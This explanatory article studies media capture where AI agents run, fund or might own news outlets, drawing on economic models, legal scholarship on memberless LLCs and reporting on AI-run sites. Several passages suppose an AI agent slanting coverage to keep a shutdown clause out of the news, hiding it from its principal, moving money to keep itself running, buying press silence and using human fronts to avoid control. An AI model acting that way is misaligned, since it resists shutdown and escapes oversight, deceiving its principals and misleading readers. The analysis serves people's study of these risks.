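# Media capture when news organisations are owned or run by AI agents

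## What media capture is, and what changes when the owner or editor is an AI

Media capture occurs when an owner or outside interest controls a news outlet's coverage at the expense of what its readers would want to know. The captor is the party whose interest the coverage serves. In existing research, captors have been people or organisations of people, such as ruling parties, advertisers and industrialists. But in 2026, AI agents also select, write and publish news at several outlets. These agents are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. Readers of any outlet have reason to ask whom it serves and how an outsider could tell.

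Readers usually have little evidence of whether an owner's interests shape a paper's coverage. Stiglitz (2017), in *Toward a taxonomy of media capture*, observes that many readers do not know of an owner's conflicts of interest even when the paper declares them, and that papers often declare nothing. The American casino magnate Sheldon Adelson launched the Israeli free daily Israel Hayom in 2007 to support Benjamin Netanyahu. The paper was fairly open about its sympathies, but it took a Supreme Court order to release the phone logs showing that Netanyahu held 223 calls with its editor between 2012 and 2015. Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, notes that the calls often matched the next morning's front page.

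### The idea and its borders

The word "capture" comes from the economics of regulation, where George Stigler's 1971 work gave economists a way to describe agencies that come to favour the industries they oversee. Stiglitz applies the idea to the press by analogy. Society relies on the press to watch the powerful, and capture occurs when one of the parties being watched gains control of it. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) formally models when a government finds it worthwhile to pay the press for silence. Schiffrin (2017) brought the concept to a wider audience in her *Introduction* to the essay collection *In the Service of Power*. She argues that the involvement of private business separates capture from older forms of government control. Her working definition comes from the political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi, who describes media that never became autonomous,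 with "vested interests, and not just the government, using them for other purposes".

Scholars disagree about how much of the media must be controlled before the term "capture" applies. Dragomir's 2019 definition requires most or all of a country's news media to belong to a cartel of government and business, so a single bought newspaper would not count. Stiglitz applies the word to one paper that will not report its owner's misdeeds. His usage suits AI agents better, since the known examples are individual sites. The University of Perugia's *What's media capture?* adopts the concept but calls it "dubious and slippery". That warning is fair, because people easily stretch the term to cover censorship, slant and error.

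Unlike censorship, which forbids publication, capture leaves a newspaper publishing. Dragomir points out that a captured system may sustain hundreds of outlets. Besley and Prat open with the example of Russia, where the 1993 constitution prohibits censorship, yet state-controlled companies owned every national broadcaster by the time the two were writing. Stiglitz thinks the word "capture" adds nothing when a government simply cuts material from news stories, and even makes a harsh relationship sound milder. He keeps censorship in his taxonomy mainly because of self-censorship, as when editors drop an investigation for fear of losing advertisers, subscribers or access to sources.

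Slant is a measurable tilt in which stories an outlet covers or how it words them. Capture tends to produce slant, but slant can arise without a captor. Stiglitz describes outlets that build an audience by showing commitment to the views of one segment of the public, and such an outlet may tilt towards its own readers. The difference between slant and capture shows when readers and patron want different things. A partisan paper is slanted but still independent if it reports a scandal on its own side because its subscribers would want to know, and captured if it buries the scandal to protect a patron.

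A reporter who gets a vote count wrong can mislead readers without serving anyone's interests. Honest mistakes by many reporters should favour different sides, so a run of mistakes that all favour one party is a reason to check whether someone has captured the outlet. Such a run is weaker evidence of capture when an AI model writes the articles, because a model's training can make it repeat the same mistake hundreds of times for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests.

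### The usual captors

Governments are the most familiar captors. In Hungary, allies of the ruling party brought nearly 500 outlets under one foundation in 2018, using a mechanism that Dragomir says bypassed competition law. Advertisers' influence is less visible. Research cited by Dragomir found that American newsrooms that depended on drug-company advertising in the 1990s and 2000s underreported the adverse effects of medicines. Wealthy owners can also capture the outlets they fund. Adelson absorbed losses on Israel Hayom that Dragomir puts at well over $200 million, which makes sense only if the return was political. Schiffrin, drawing on the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, expects more owners of this type because people own news outlets for power, public service or profit, and power matters more as profits shrink.

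Technology companies joined the list later. The scholar Efrat Nechushtai uses the term "infrastructural capture" for publishers that must report critically on Google and Facebook while relying on them for distribution, data and revenue, as Columbia Journalism Review explains. AI companies also pay publishers directly through licensing deals. News Corp, for instance, signed a $250 million agreement with OpenAI. Dragomir argues that such contracts tie newsroom income to the growth of an industry that the same newsrooms should scrutinise. This is a conflict of interest, but the existence of a contract doesn't prove that it changed any particular article.

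Capture can also happen without a purchase or a threat. Stiglitz calls it cognitive capture when reporters come to think like the people they cover. Before the 2008 financial crisis, business journalists spent their days with bankers and one another, and few questioned the lending boom. Reporters who followed the consensus risked little, since even leading economists had missed the bubble, while a lone sceptic who turned out wrong would have lost standing. Stiglitz considers this the most corrosive form of capture because it is often unintended, and because readers can discount an owner's editorials but have no comparable way to discount an assumption the whole press shares.

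### Owner, funder and operator

Three roles give a party leverage over coverage. An owner can sell or close the outlet and appoint its managers. A funder provides money through advertising, subsidies or bribes. An operator decides each day what the outlet covers, how it words the stories and when it publishes them.

One party may hold all three. From about 2016, Egypt's General Intelligence Service used front companies to buy television channels, newspapers and news portals. It financed them and sent some of the channels lists of forbidden topics for election coverage. The businessman Ahmed Abu Hashima was the public face of companies in which nominees like him held little equity, according to the Egyptian news site Mada Masr. The intelligence service was the beneficial owner, meaning the party that ultimately controls or profits from an outlet, whoever is named on the register.

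In other cases the roles are separate. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, influenced media companies by bribing them. Besley and Prat report that these bribes were about a hundred times larger than those he paid to judges and politicians. Ownership also doesn't always lead to capture. Stiglitz cites the BBC as a publicly owned broadcaster whose programming remains balanced. Knowing who owns an outlet is therefore useful, but it doesn't establish whether the outlet is captured or by whom.

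AI changes the operator's role first. A human owner who wants to bend the news has to work through editors and reporters, some of whom may refuse, resign or talk to a rival paper. Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024) lists professional norms and resistance from news workers among the forces that limit what AI does to journalism. When agents do the work, few people remain who could resist, and one line in a standing instruction can affect every article at once. However, pressure on human editors can be harder to trace. According to Dragomir, Russian editors learn what is permissible at informal weekly meetings and then adjust their coverage without further orders, which leaves little on paper. An AI agent's instructions are written text that an auditor could read, though much depends on whether anyone outside the outlet has the right to request them.

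### Four cases

Discussions of "AI-controlled media" often run together situations that differ in who could stop the presses. The table separates them.

| Case | Who owns or funds it | Who operates it | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted outlet | People or their organisations | Journalists who use AI tools | Extensive |
| Human-owned AI-run newsroom | People or their organisations | AI agents, with more or less human review | Several examples |
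| Agent-backed outlet | An AI agent, through a human or a company | People, AI agents or both | No known example |
| Agent-controlled outlet | An AI agent that no human can overrule | AI agents | No known example |

AI-assisted outlets were common before 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in the News* drew on interviews with 134 news workers at 35 organisations, including the Guardian, the Washington Post and Bayerischer Rundfunk. Most publishers, especially smaller ones, used AI from large technology companies because they could not afford to build their own, and the study warns that this dependence may be hard to reverse. The most likely new captor of these outlets is the company that supplies their AI.

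In an AI-run newsroom, agents do most of the selecting, writing, checking and publishing. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that have handed research, writing and fact-checking to AI systems. The amount of human review varies between them, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One of the American outlets, RuntimeWire, took about six minutes to publish a story after its founder fed in a conference transcript. These publishers are identifiable, but in April 2026 *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston) exposed The Wire by Acutus, an American site whose operators gave no names.

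In an agent-backed outlet, the money or the orders would come from an AI agent, and the human or company on the register would act as its nominee, much as Abu Hashima did for the intelligence service. The nearest published experiment falls short of this. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, gave each of four AI models a radio station, $20 and a directive to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. Barrett Media (2026) reports that the models controlled programming and finances for roughly six months and that the only real sponsorship deal brought in $45. The company supplied the starting money and set the goal, so the stations resemble human-owned, AI-run newsrooms in which the AI also controls a small budget. The lack of a known agent-backed outlet is only modest evidence that none exists, because the purpose of a nominee is to hide the beneficial owner.

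To count as agent-controlled, an outlet must meet an even stricter test: no person can change the agent's instructions, cut off its money or shut it down. The AI Times (2026), a site that launched in January, describes its agents as "independent reporters and editors" and denies that they are tools for human journalists. But somebody may still control the site's hosting or pay for the models, and could then overrule any of the agents. Without evidence about who does, the site belongs with the AI-run newsrooms whose owners are unclear.

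### Three kinds of goal

Who controls an outlet is one matter, and what the controlling party is trying to achieve is another. An agent normally acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. Its coverage can bend for reasons that do or do not trace back to that principal:

- An assigned goal is an aim that a human principal gave the agent.
- A trained leaning is a tendency that a model carries from its training and that nobody at the outlet chose.
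- A self-directed goal is an aim that an agent pursues although no principal gave it.

Suppose an AI-run newsroom is covering a state legislature's debate on a bill to regulate AI. The bill would require developers to test their models before release, hold developers liable for serious harm, and require any business that runs on AI agents to keep a working way to shut them down.

If the owner is a public relations firm whose client opposes the bill, the captors are people, who distort the coverage through the goal they assign the agent. The agent runs a critical story in the week of the vote, quotes economists who predict job losses and sends the sponsors questions that presuppose the answer. In a similar real case, the Acutus site's "reporter", which Johnston concludes was almost certainly a bot, sought comment on a Tennessee AI bill in an email that had loaded framing and a finished headline.

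If the owner has no view on the bill and asks only for accurate coverage, the model may still give more space to company statements because they are plentiful and well written, or it may treat any measure with "safety" in its title as sensible. This leaning would come from training, so knowing the owner's interests would not help anyone predict its direction. The Andon Labs radio stations suggest how much the choice of model can matter. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how the same starting prompt and budget led to four very different personalities. According to Barrett Media, Anthropic's Claude spent its money on protest songs. But each model ran only one station, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model's stable tendencies from chance events in a single run.

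A leaning that a model picks up in training fits the definition of capture awkwardly. If it serves nobody in particular, it is slant. If it favours the company that trained the model, that company benefits as a captor would, possibly without having intended it, and the situation is close to Stiglitz's cognitive capture. Like cognitive capture, the leaning can also affect outlets with unrelated owners, because they may use the same model. A reader who compares two of them could find the same omission in both and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

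An agent pursuing a goal of its own would slant less of the coverage. It might report the testing and liability rules fairly but omit the shutdown clause, or quote only the clause's opponents, because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing that goal. Its principal might be indifferent to the clause or even support it. This example is hypothetical, and no news outlet is known to have behaved this way.

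An investigator with access to the newsroom could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the tilt disappears when the principal gives new instructions, an assigned goal probably caused it. If it survives new instructions but disappears when another model takes over, that suggests a cause in the original model. It is hardest to tell whether hostility to the shutdown clause is a habit of phrasing the model picked up from its training text or part of a plan to stay in operation, because a single article would read the same either way. Evidence of a plan would have to come from the agent's other actions, such as hiding the clause from its own principal or moving money to keep itself running.

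## How an AI agent could come to own, fund or control a news outlet

An AI agent cannot buy a newspaper in its own name, because software is not a legal person. The buyer and seller must each be a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and go to court. An AI agent also cannot represent a buyer in the strict legal sense, because agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. It could therefore become an owner only through a company or a person who signs for it. Funding an outlet or influencing its coverage takes less paperwork. No AI agent is known to have acquired a news outlet, but human buyers have already used several of the methods an AI agent would need.

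### A company run by software

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company with no human in charge. His method relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, can write almost any internal rules they like into a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

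1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company would be the legal person, and the software would make its decisions. Like any other company, it could buy a news site's web address, archive and trademarks.

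Lawyers disagree about whether the company would survive its founder's departure. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an operating agreement can change or remove this default. New York's law allows 180 days, or any other period the agreement sets.

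Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, replies that a company with no members is no longer an LLC, since New York's statute defines one as an organisation "of one or more persons". He also thinks legislators plainly expected human beings to be in control, and notes that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her". Bayern answers that definitions do not override a statute's working rules, and that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires". He thinks the pronouns prove little, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Bayern's argument about the wording is stronger. But a rule that allows an LLC 90 or 180 days without members seems meant to give it time to find a successor, and a judge could reasonably refuse to read it as letting an LLC exist permanently without owners.

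Bayern also describes arrangements that avoid the problem. A founder could set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, leaving no human members in either. Alternatively, the operating agreement could make human members powerless. Bayern imagines a company whose members are 1,000 scattered strangers, where any change needs 990 votes and 20 members have been paid in advance to vote no. Such a scheme needs acceptance from only one state, because other states leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed. Operating agreements are also private, so an opponent would first have to discover the scheme.

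A company of this kind would still have to obey outside law. A state could move to dissolve it, and anyone it libelled could sue. If nobody appeared in its defence, the court could rule against it by default, so Bayern suggests putting a lawyer on retainer from the start. News publishers are sued more often than most small businesses, and an outlet without members would need a willing lawyer, and the money to pay one, for as long as it published.

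LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's legal reasoning and finds it alarming. An algorithmic entity is a legal entity with no human controller. It would have the right to own property and make contracts and, importantly for a publisher, to speak freely and spend money on political campaigns. LoPucki doubts that governments could stop such entities, because algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and a company can move to avoid a jurisdiction's rules. American states compete to sell company charters, which discourages them from tightening the rules, and they often do not know who controls the companies they create.

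LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because they have no body to imprison. But the absence of members may add little to the danger. Bayern observes that a single cooperative human can authorise software to run an ordinary company, and that this person's formal power to change the rules makes little practical difference as long as they don't use it. A ban on memberless companies would not prevent this simpler arrangement.

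The same gap affects laws that deny personhood to AI, which Idaho has had since 2022 and Utah since 2024. These laws prevent software from becoming a legal person, but in Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would address such schemes more directly by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company managers. But a company formed in another state might escape the ban on AI managers, for the reason Bayern gives about internal governance.

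Other laws let software help manage companies. A Vermont statute quoted by Bayern created a type of LLC that may run "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". In 2022 the Marshall Islands recognised decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that manage shared funds through rules written in software, usually with members who vote. According to the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, an unsigned web page, no such framework yet covers a fully autonomous organisation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation" that AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property and go to court in its own name. An AI-run newsroom could take this form, but courts and regulators would have human owners to pursue.

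### Money of its own

An agent that controls a company still has to pay for an outlet. Banks want to know who their customers are, but holding and spending cryptocurrency requires only a private key, which is a secret string of characters. Bayern's first essay on the subject, *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), argued that bitcoin made "independently wealthy software" possible for this reason. LoPucki collects suggestions for how such software might earn money, including vending machines, file storage, bike rental and online gambling.

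The best-known wealthy AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey connected to the social network X. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Strangers then launched a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts and gave it a share, which by October of that year was worth more than $1 million on paper. The case shows that an AI can attract money, but because Ayrey kept custody of the wallet, it is weak evidence that an AI can keep or spend money against a human's wishes. AI agents have earned much less from ordinary trade. The Andon Labs radio stations, for instance, earned $45 from sponsorship.

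A small news title costs more than that, but less than Truth Terminal's holding at its height. The Singapore-based publisher Brown Brothers Media (2025) announced that it had paid a six-figure sum for Silicon Canals, a Dutch site about European start-ups. Large titles are far more expensive, even in decline. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that BuzzFeed sold for $120 million after its advertising revenue had fallen from $205.8 million to $91.7 million in four years. An agent would be much more likely to afford a trade publication or a hobby site than a national newsroom.

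An agent's funds would also be insecure, because anyone who runs the server where it stores its key may be able to copy the key and empty the wallet. The agent could not sue to recover the money unless a company or a person did so for it. If a seller wanted dollars, the agent would probably have to use an exchange or a bank, and so go through an identity check.

Funding coverage takes less money and fewer signatures than buying an outlet. In *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026), an investigation for the British trade magazine Press Gazette, a marketing specialist explains that marketers routinely pay established sites to host articles, usually in special sections, because search engines rank those sites highly. An agent with a payment account could place such articles by email. It would need the cooperation of only one person, a publisher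 who sells space without asking many questions about the customer.

### A human front

The simplest way for an AI agent to get round the law is to have a person sign as a front. If that person acts for a company that the agent runs, the company becomes the owner. But if they act for the agent alone, there is no principal in law, so the person owns whatever they have bought.

Sellers do not always insist on knowing who the buyer is. Waugh spoke to the owner of a sports site who sold it in 2024 to an individual with "little digital footprint". The owner remembered finding the approach strange, but was happy to proceed if the money arrived, which it did, quickly and in full. He learned only later that the real buyer was Clickout Media, a British company that earns money by sending readers to online casinos. Humans run Clickout, but nothing in the seller's account suggests that he would have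 noticed if the instructions had come from software.

The sale of Deadspin, an American sports site, is a similar case. The buyer was Lineup Publishing, and at first nobody outside could find a person behind it. 404 Media describes how reporters traced it through a poorly protected internet address and a file on the site that contained a gambling marketer's name. Lineup then confirmed the new ownership in a statement. The reporters succeeded because the buyer had been careless and because Deadspin was famous enough for people to look. A little-known trade title might not attract that effort.

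Fronts can betray whoever hires them. Bayern considers an arrangement with a single human member fragile, because that person can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's profits. A human captor can threaten or sue a disloyal front, but an agent could sue only through a company, which the front might control. Bayern proposes recruiting several people who support the project, requiring their unanimous consent for any interference, and having each promise by contract not to interfere. This would make it harder for one member to take the profits, but more people could then talk to a reporter or a prosecutor.

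The front need not know that they are working for an AI agent. The agent could hire someone by email to act for a supposed investor who wanted to stay private, and pay them through the company. That would reduce the risk that the front betrays the agent for ideological reasons, but they could still take the asset for themselves.

### Buying a trusted name

Brown Brothers Media shows how easily someone can buy a reputable publication just for its name. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, run the company. According to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the technology site Futurism (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), it bought publications with an established speciality and filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Former insiders told Futurism that the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as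 it turned to AI.

Together, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) and the company's own announcements in *Expanding Our Network* and *Company News* list at least 18 sites. The brothers had founded several of these and bought others, including the business site DMNews, the vegan lifestyle magazine VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily. The company claimed more than 50 million page views a month and 200 million readers in 2025, figures that outsiders cannot easily check.

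The sellers had little protection after the sale. When Brown Brothers bought Silicon Canals in November 2025, it promised in its announcement that the site would keep its brand identity and editorial focus under the existing editor-in-chief, and the site's founder praised the buyer's commitment to independent technology journalism. Ten months later, Futurism listed the site among the company's content mills. Maggie Ortlieb, the founder of VegOut, ran the magazine for about ten years before selling it in 2025. AV Club's *Read This* quotes her as regretting that the new owners "turned it into just another AI-written content website".

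Staff may object to a sale without being able to stop it. Before Military.com, an American site for service members, was sold, its union warned management in writing that buyers like those pursuing the site turned reputable publications into "clickbait content farms". The sale went ahead, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Readers have even less say, and many will not notice a change of owner if the logo and web address stay the same.

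The value of a bought name depends heavily on Google, which seemed to supply most of Brown Brothers' traffic. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the company's articles often filled the top of Google News's "For You" page. When the reporters first approached Google, it gave a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. Brown Brothers deleted large amounts of content after the reporters began asking questions, and by 30 September, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared, it had halted publishing "for now". According to the Greek news report *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (Madata.GR, 2026), in early October its sites were gone from Google News and very hard to find through ordinary search.

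Clickout's titles followed a similar course on a larger scale. A former employee told Waugh that the company might own up to 300 sites. For a time, it kept some human reporters on their usual subjects while adding more and more casino links and AI-written articles. The reporters believed their work was meant to preserve each site's reputation. Google appears to have removed several of the sites from its results, after which Clickout laid off staff or abandoned the titles. The practice extends beyond these two companies. An awards page, *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, credits the Wired reporter with finding an entrepreneur in Serbia who operated more than 2,000 taken-over sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily.

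These buyers wanted clicks, and the volume of articles they needed helped to expose them. A buyer who wanted influence could instead leave most of a site's coverage alone and publish a few slanted stories in the weeks before a vote, giving Google and rival reporters little reason to look. The search companies' penalties are therefore a better defence against content mills than against careful political buyers, whether human or AI.

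An open purchase can also leave a respected title with very few journalists. The Canadian software company Redbrick openly bought the business site Quartz in 2025. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that by October 2026 nearly all of the website's daily reporting carried one person's byline, and that this person had published at least 52 articles on a single day with heavy help from AI. Quartz still offers newsletters and a podcast that appear to contain original journalism, but an agent that took over the website's production would meet resistance from very few people.

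### Dependence without ownership

An outlet can keep its owner, editors and reputation and still come to depend on an AI company. The closest example is OpenAI's deal with Axios, an American news company that publishes local newsletters. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay for new newsletters over three years, beginning with four cities and later adding nine more newsletters. It also gives Axios staff free credits for its tools, and may train its models on Axios's free coverage.

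CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) examines the terms of OpenAI's funding deal with Axios. The companies will not disclose the sum, or whether the deal prevents Axios from suing OpenAI. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, says the contract is "silent" on the separation between funding and editorial decisions because both sides took Axios's independence for granted. Most Axios stories about OpenAI do not mention the deal unless they concern media partnerships, and one employee said the lack of transparency had made some reporters uneasy.

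Since OpenAI began funding it, Axios has covered allegations that ChatGPT contributed to teenagers' suicides, and its local reporters in cities where OpenAI helped fund coverage have reported on disputes over data centres. These examples are evidence against outright suppression of unfavourable stories, but they cannot show whether editors drop smaller stories or soften their wording. Testing that would require comparing Axios's coverage of OpenAI before and after the deal with coverage at similar outlets that took no money from OpenAI.

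The timetable gives OpenAI some leverage even if nobody intends to use it. The funding runs for three years, but Axios's local operation does not yet make a profit, and VandeHei would consider it a great success if every city were profitable within five years. A newsletter still losing money when the funding ends would need another backer or a renewed deal. VandeHei thinks readers can judge for themselves whether the coverage favours a sponsor, but that is hard when the story they are reading does not name the sponsor.

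Besides Axios, OpenAI supports the Lenfest Institute, the publishers' association WAN-IFRA and the American Journalism Project, whose dozens of publications span 38 states, according to its *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026). Newsrooms also use its models in editorial work. The Philadelphia Inquirer built a tool that summarises public meetings across dozens of towns and school districts and ranks what happened by newsworthiness. Reporters and editors wrote the criteria, so people still make an important part of the judgement. But if the model consistently misinterprets one kind of dispute, reporters may never learn that those disputes took place.

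Felix Simon, who wrote the Columbia Journalism Review study of AI in newsrooms, argues that such reliance gives technology companies power over publishers without buying them. A publisher that builds its work around one supplier becomes vulnerable to changes in that supplier's prices and priorities. Publishers' use of the tools can also help the supplier improve them, which deepens the dependence. Simon's interviews, from 2021 to 2023, included no local newsrooms, the kind that OpenAI's grants now reach. Interviews are also better evidence that editors worry about dependence than that it changed a story.

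Infrastructural capture, as Efrat Nechushtai calls it, could produce such a change without any instruction from the supplier, because a newsroom has reason to avoid conflict with a company whose services it needs. The argument is stronger for AI suppliers than for Google and Facebook, which mostly affected how articles reached readers, because an AI supplier's model may also help choose and write the articles. Competition between suppliers weakens the effect, since a publisher that can switch models in an afternoon has much less to fear from any one supplier. Cash grants are harder to replace, because few other funders offer to pay for new local newsrooms.

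## When it pays to capture the press: the economic model

Whether any of these routes pays depends on how much a captor gains by keeping a story out of the news and how much it costs to keep every outlet quiet. Besley and Prat compare the two in a model whose captor is a politician seeking re-election. The algebra doesn't depend on the captor being human, so the model can also help show which news markets would be cheap for an AI agent to capture.

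### The price of silence

Suppose a politician has done something that would lose them the next election if voters found out, and n outlets have proof of it. The story would bring in total audience revenue of a, through sales, subscriptions or advertising. Readers divide equally among the outlets that print it, so if m outlets do, each earns a/m. An outlet that doesn't print the story earns nothing from it. One report is enough to inform every voter.

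The politician gains r from staying in office and can privately offer each outlet a payment t in return for silence. The outlet receives t/τ, where the transaction cost τ reflects how hard it is to pass money or favours to an outlet without losing some of their value or getting caught. The outlet receives the whole payment if τ is 1 and half of it if τ is 2.

A single report ruins the captor, so the captor will buy either every outlet or none. An outlet that receives a serious offer can therefore infer that all its rivals are taking money too. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn all the revenue, a, rather than the a/n it would earn if every outlet published. It accepts only if t/τ is at least a, so the captor must pay it at least τa. Silencing all n outlets costs nτa, and the captor pays when nτa is no more than r.

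Suppose r is 100, a is 10, τ is 1 and there are twelve outlets. If all of them published the story, the industry would earn 10, or about 0.83 per outlet. Buying their silence would cost the captor 120, twelve times what the industry could earn from the story. This is more than the 100 the captor stands to gain, so the captor makes no offers and the story comes out. The table changes one assumption at a time.

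| Change to the starting case | Parties to pay | Price of each | Cost of silence | Press when r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 outlets | 10 | 120 | Free |
| Audience revenue a falls to 5 | 12 outlets | 5 | 60 | Captured |
| Four owners hold the twelve titles | 4 owners | 10 | 40 | Captured |
| The captor founds 100 outlets of its own | 12 outlets | 10 | 120 | Free |

When audience revenue falls, an outlet loses less money by burying a scoop, so its silence costs less to buy. Besley and Prat therefore treat a press that earns good money from its readers as harder to capture.

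Concentrated ownership lowers the cost of capture because an owner with three titles makes one decision for all of them. The three titles would earn 10 if the owner refused the bribe, so a payment of 10 silences them all. Counting titles therefore overstates how well a market is protected from capture. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, assigned owners to 9,761 news sites and found markets were typically 1.3 times as concentrated by owner as by outlet. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median market was as concentrated as one with about six equal owners.

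The captor's hundred new outlets do not increase n, because n counts only outlets that would publish the story if nobody paid them, and the captor's own sites never would. Although a reader might see 112 titles, only twelve of them offer any protection.

The transaction cost also depends on who owns the press. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, and low for private owners whose other businesses a government can help. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three largest national newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports. Such a favour can be worth more to the owner than it costs the government, which puts τ below 1. If τ were 0.5, silencing the twelve outlets would cost 60. A government can also reward outlets that keep quiet with exclusive interviews instead of money, though an interview loses value as more rivals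 get one.

The example so far assumes that all twelve outlets have the proof. Besley and Prat also consider outlets that choose how much to spend on reporting, and stories that vary in difficulty. If only three outlets are good enough to uncover a scandal, hiding it costs 30, even in a market that looked safe with twelve. Hard stories may therefore stay hidden while easy ones come out. The captor pays only the outlets with strong reporting, because the others have no evidence to withhold. The prospect of a bribe even encourages some outlets to invest in reporting, since exclusive evidence is valuable to the captor as well as to readers.

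Besley and Prat compare the model with data from 88 countries. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years in countries where five outlets held more than three-quarters of the newspaper market, and 5.3 years in the others. They call this evidence crude. It fits the model, but the same pattern could also arise because rulers who stay in office long enough can close or buy up rival papers.

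### Extending the model to an AI captor

What follows extends Besley and Prat's model, which was not about AI, to a captor that is an AI agent working either for a human principal or towards a goal of its own. No AI agent is known to have tried to buy the silence of the press. Such an agent might value silence very highly, for instance if a story would lead people to shut it down, but it could not pay more than the money it controls.

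Cheap AI production could protect the press by letting more outlets enter. In Besley and Prat's version with free entry, newcomers join as long as their expected audience revenue covers a set-up cost, c. If q is the chance that outlets find proof of wrongdoing, about qa/c outlets enter a free market. With q at 0.5 and c at 0.4, that is about 12 outlets. If AI halves c to 0.2, 25 outlets enter and silencing them all costs 250. But this works only if the newcomers are independent and can find the proof, so a site that rewrites press releases does not count towards n.

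AI may also reduce what a scoop earns. If a chatbot can summarise an exclusive minutes after publication, fewer people need to visit the outlet that paid for the reporting. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model news producers that depend on visits for revenue and produce less as readers get more of their information elsewhere. Publishers could lose money even if their readers stay. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models a moderately reliable AI that wins no customers but forces publishers to cut their prices to keep the ones they have. These models explain how revenue could fall but don't estimate by how much.

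An equal proportional fall in set-up costs does not offset a fall in revenue, because lower revenue reduces both the number of outlets that enter and the price of silencing each one. Together, the two conditions imply that the press stays free only if qτa²/c is greater than r, ignoring fractions of an outlet. Because a is squared, set-up costs must fall by three-quarters to make up for a halving of revenue. If both halve, twelve outlets still enter, but silencing them costs 60 instead of 120.

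AI agents could raise or lower transaction costs, τ. An agent could lower τ by paying publishers in cryptocurrency, or by offering free articles and software that take little computing to produce and save a small newsroom a salary. Identity checks at banks, and human fronts who want a share of the money, would raise it.

A captor can own titles instead of bribing them. If it owned three of the twelve, it would have nine left to pay, at a cost of 90. If it owned all twelve, silence would cost only the 10 in audience revenue that its titles gave up. These figures exclude the price of buying the titles. A seller who takes the buyer for an ordinary investor will ask for roughly what the title earns in normal times, while a seller who knows the buyer needs every title in the market can hold out for much more. A captor therefore has a financial reason to hide behind nominees, on top of the legal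 reasons an AI agent would have.

A shared AI model could silence many outlets without any payment. If twelve AI-run newsrooms with twelve different owners all used the same model to decide which documents deserve a story, and that model consistently passed over one kind of evidence, none of the twelve would report it. Whether or not somebody arranged the omission, the public's chance of learning about the evidence depends on how many separate judgements are made about it. A single newsroom that used a different model, or had a reporter who read the documents, could still break the story.

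### When more competition makes capture cheaper

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that one honest outlet informs everyone. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, some voters look for political news and will find a scandal wherever it appears. The rest read for sport, gossip or gardening, and learn of the scandal only if their usual outlet prints it. The politician needs to keep only half of the voters uninformed. The model also assumes that doubling an outlet's readership more than doubles its revenue.

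In their main example, 40% of voters follow politics, revenue rises with the square of readership, and staying in office is worth 1 to the politician. Under their formula, silencing the press costs 0.64 with one outlet and 1.28 with five, so competition at first protects the press, as in Besley and Prat. With a sixth outlet, the cost drops to 0.40. The politician can now leave one outlet free because its report reaches exactly half the electorate (the 40% who follow politics and a sixth of everyone else), and the model gives ties to the incumbent. A bribed outlet that broke its silence would share the politically interested readers with this free rival, so the price of each of the five bribed outlets falls from 0.256 to 0.08. The press is captured with three outlets or fewer, free with four or five, and captured again with six or more.

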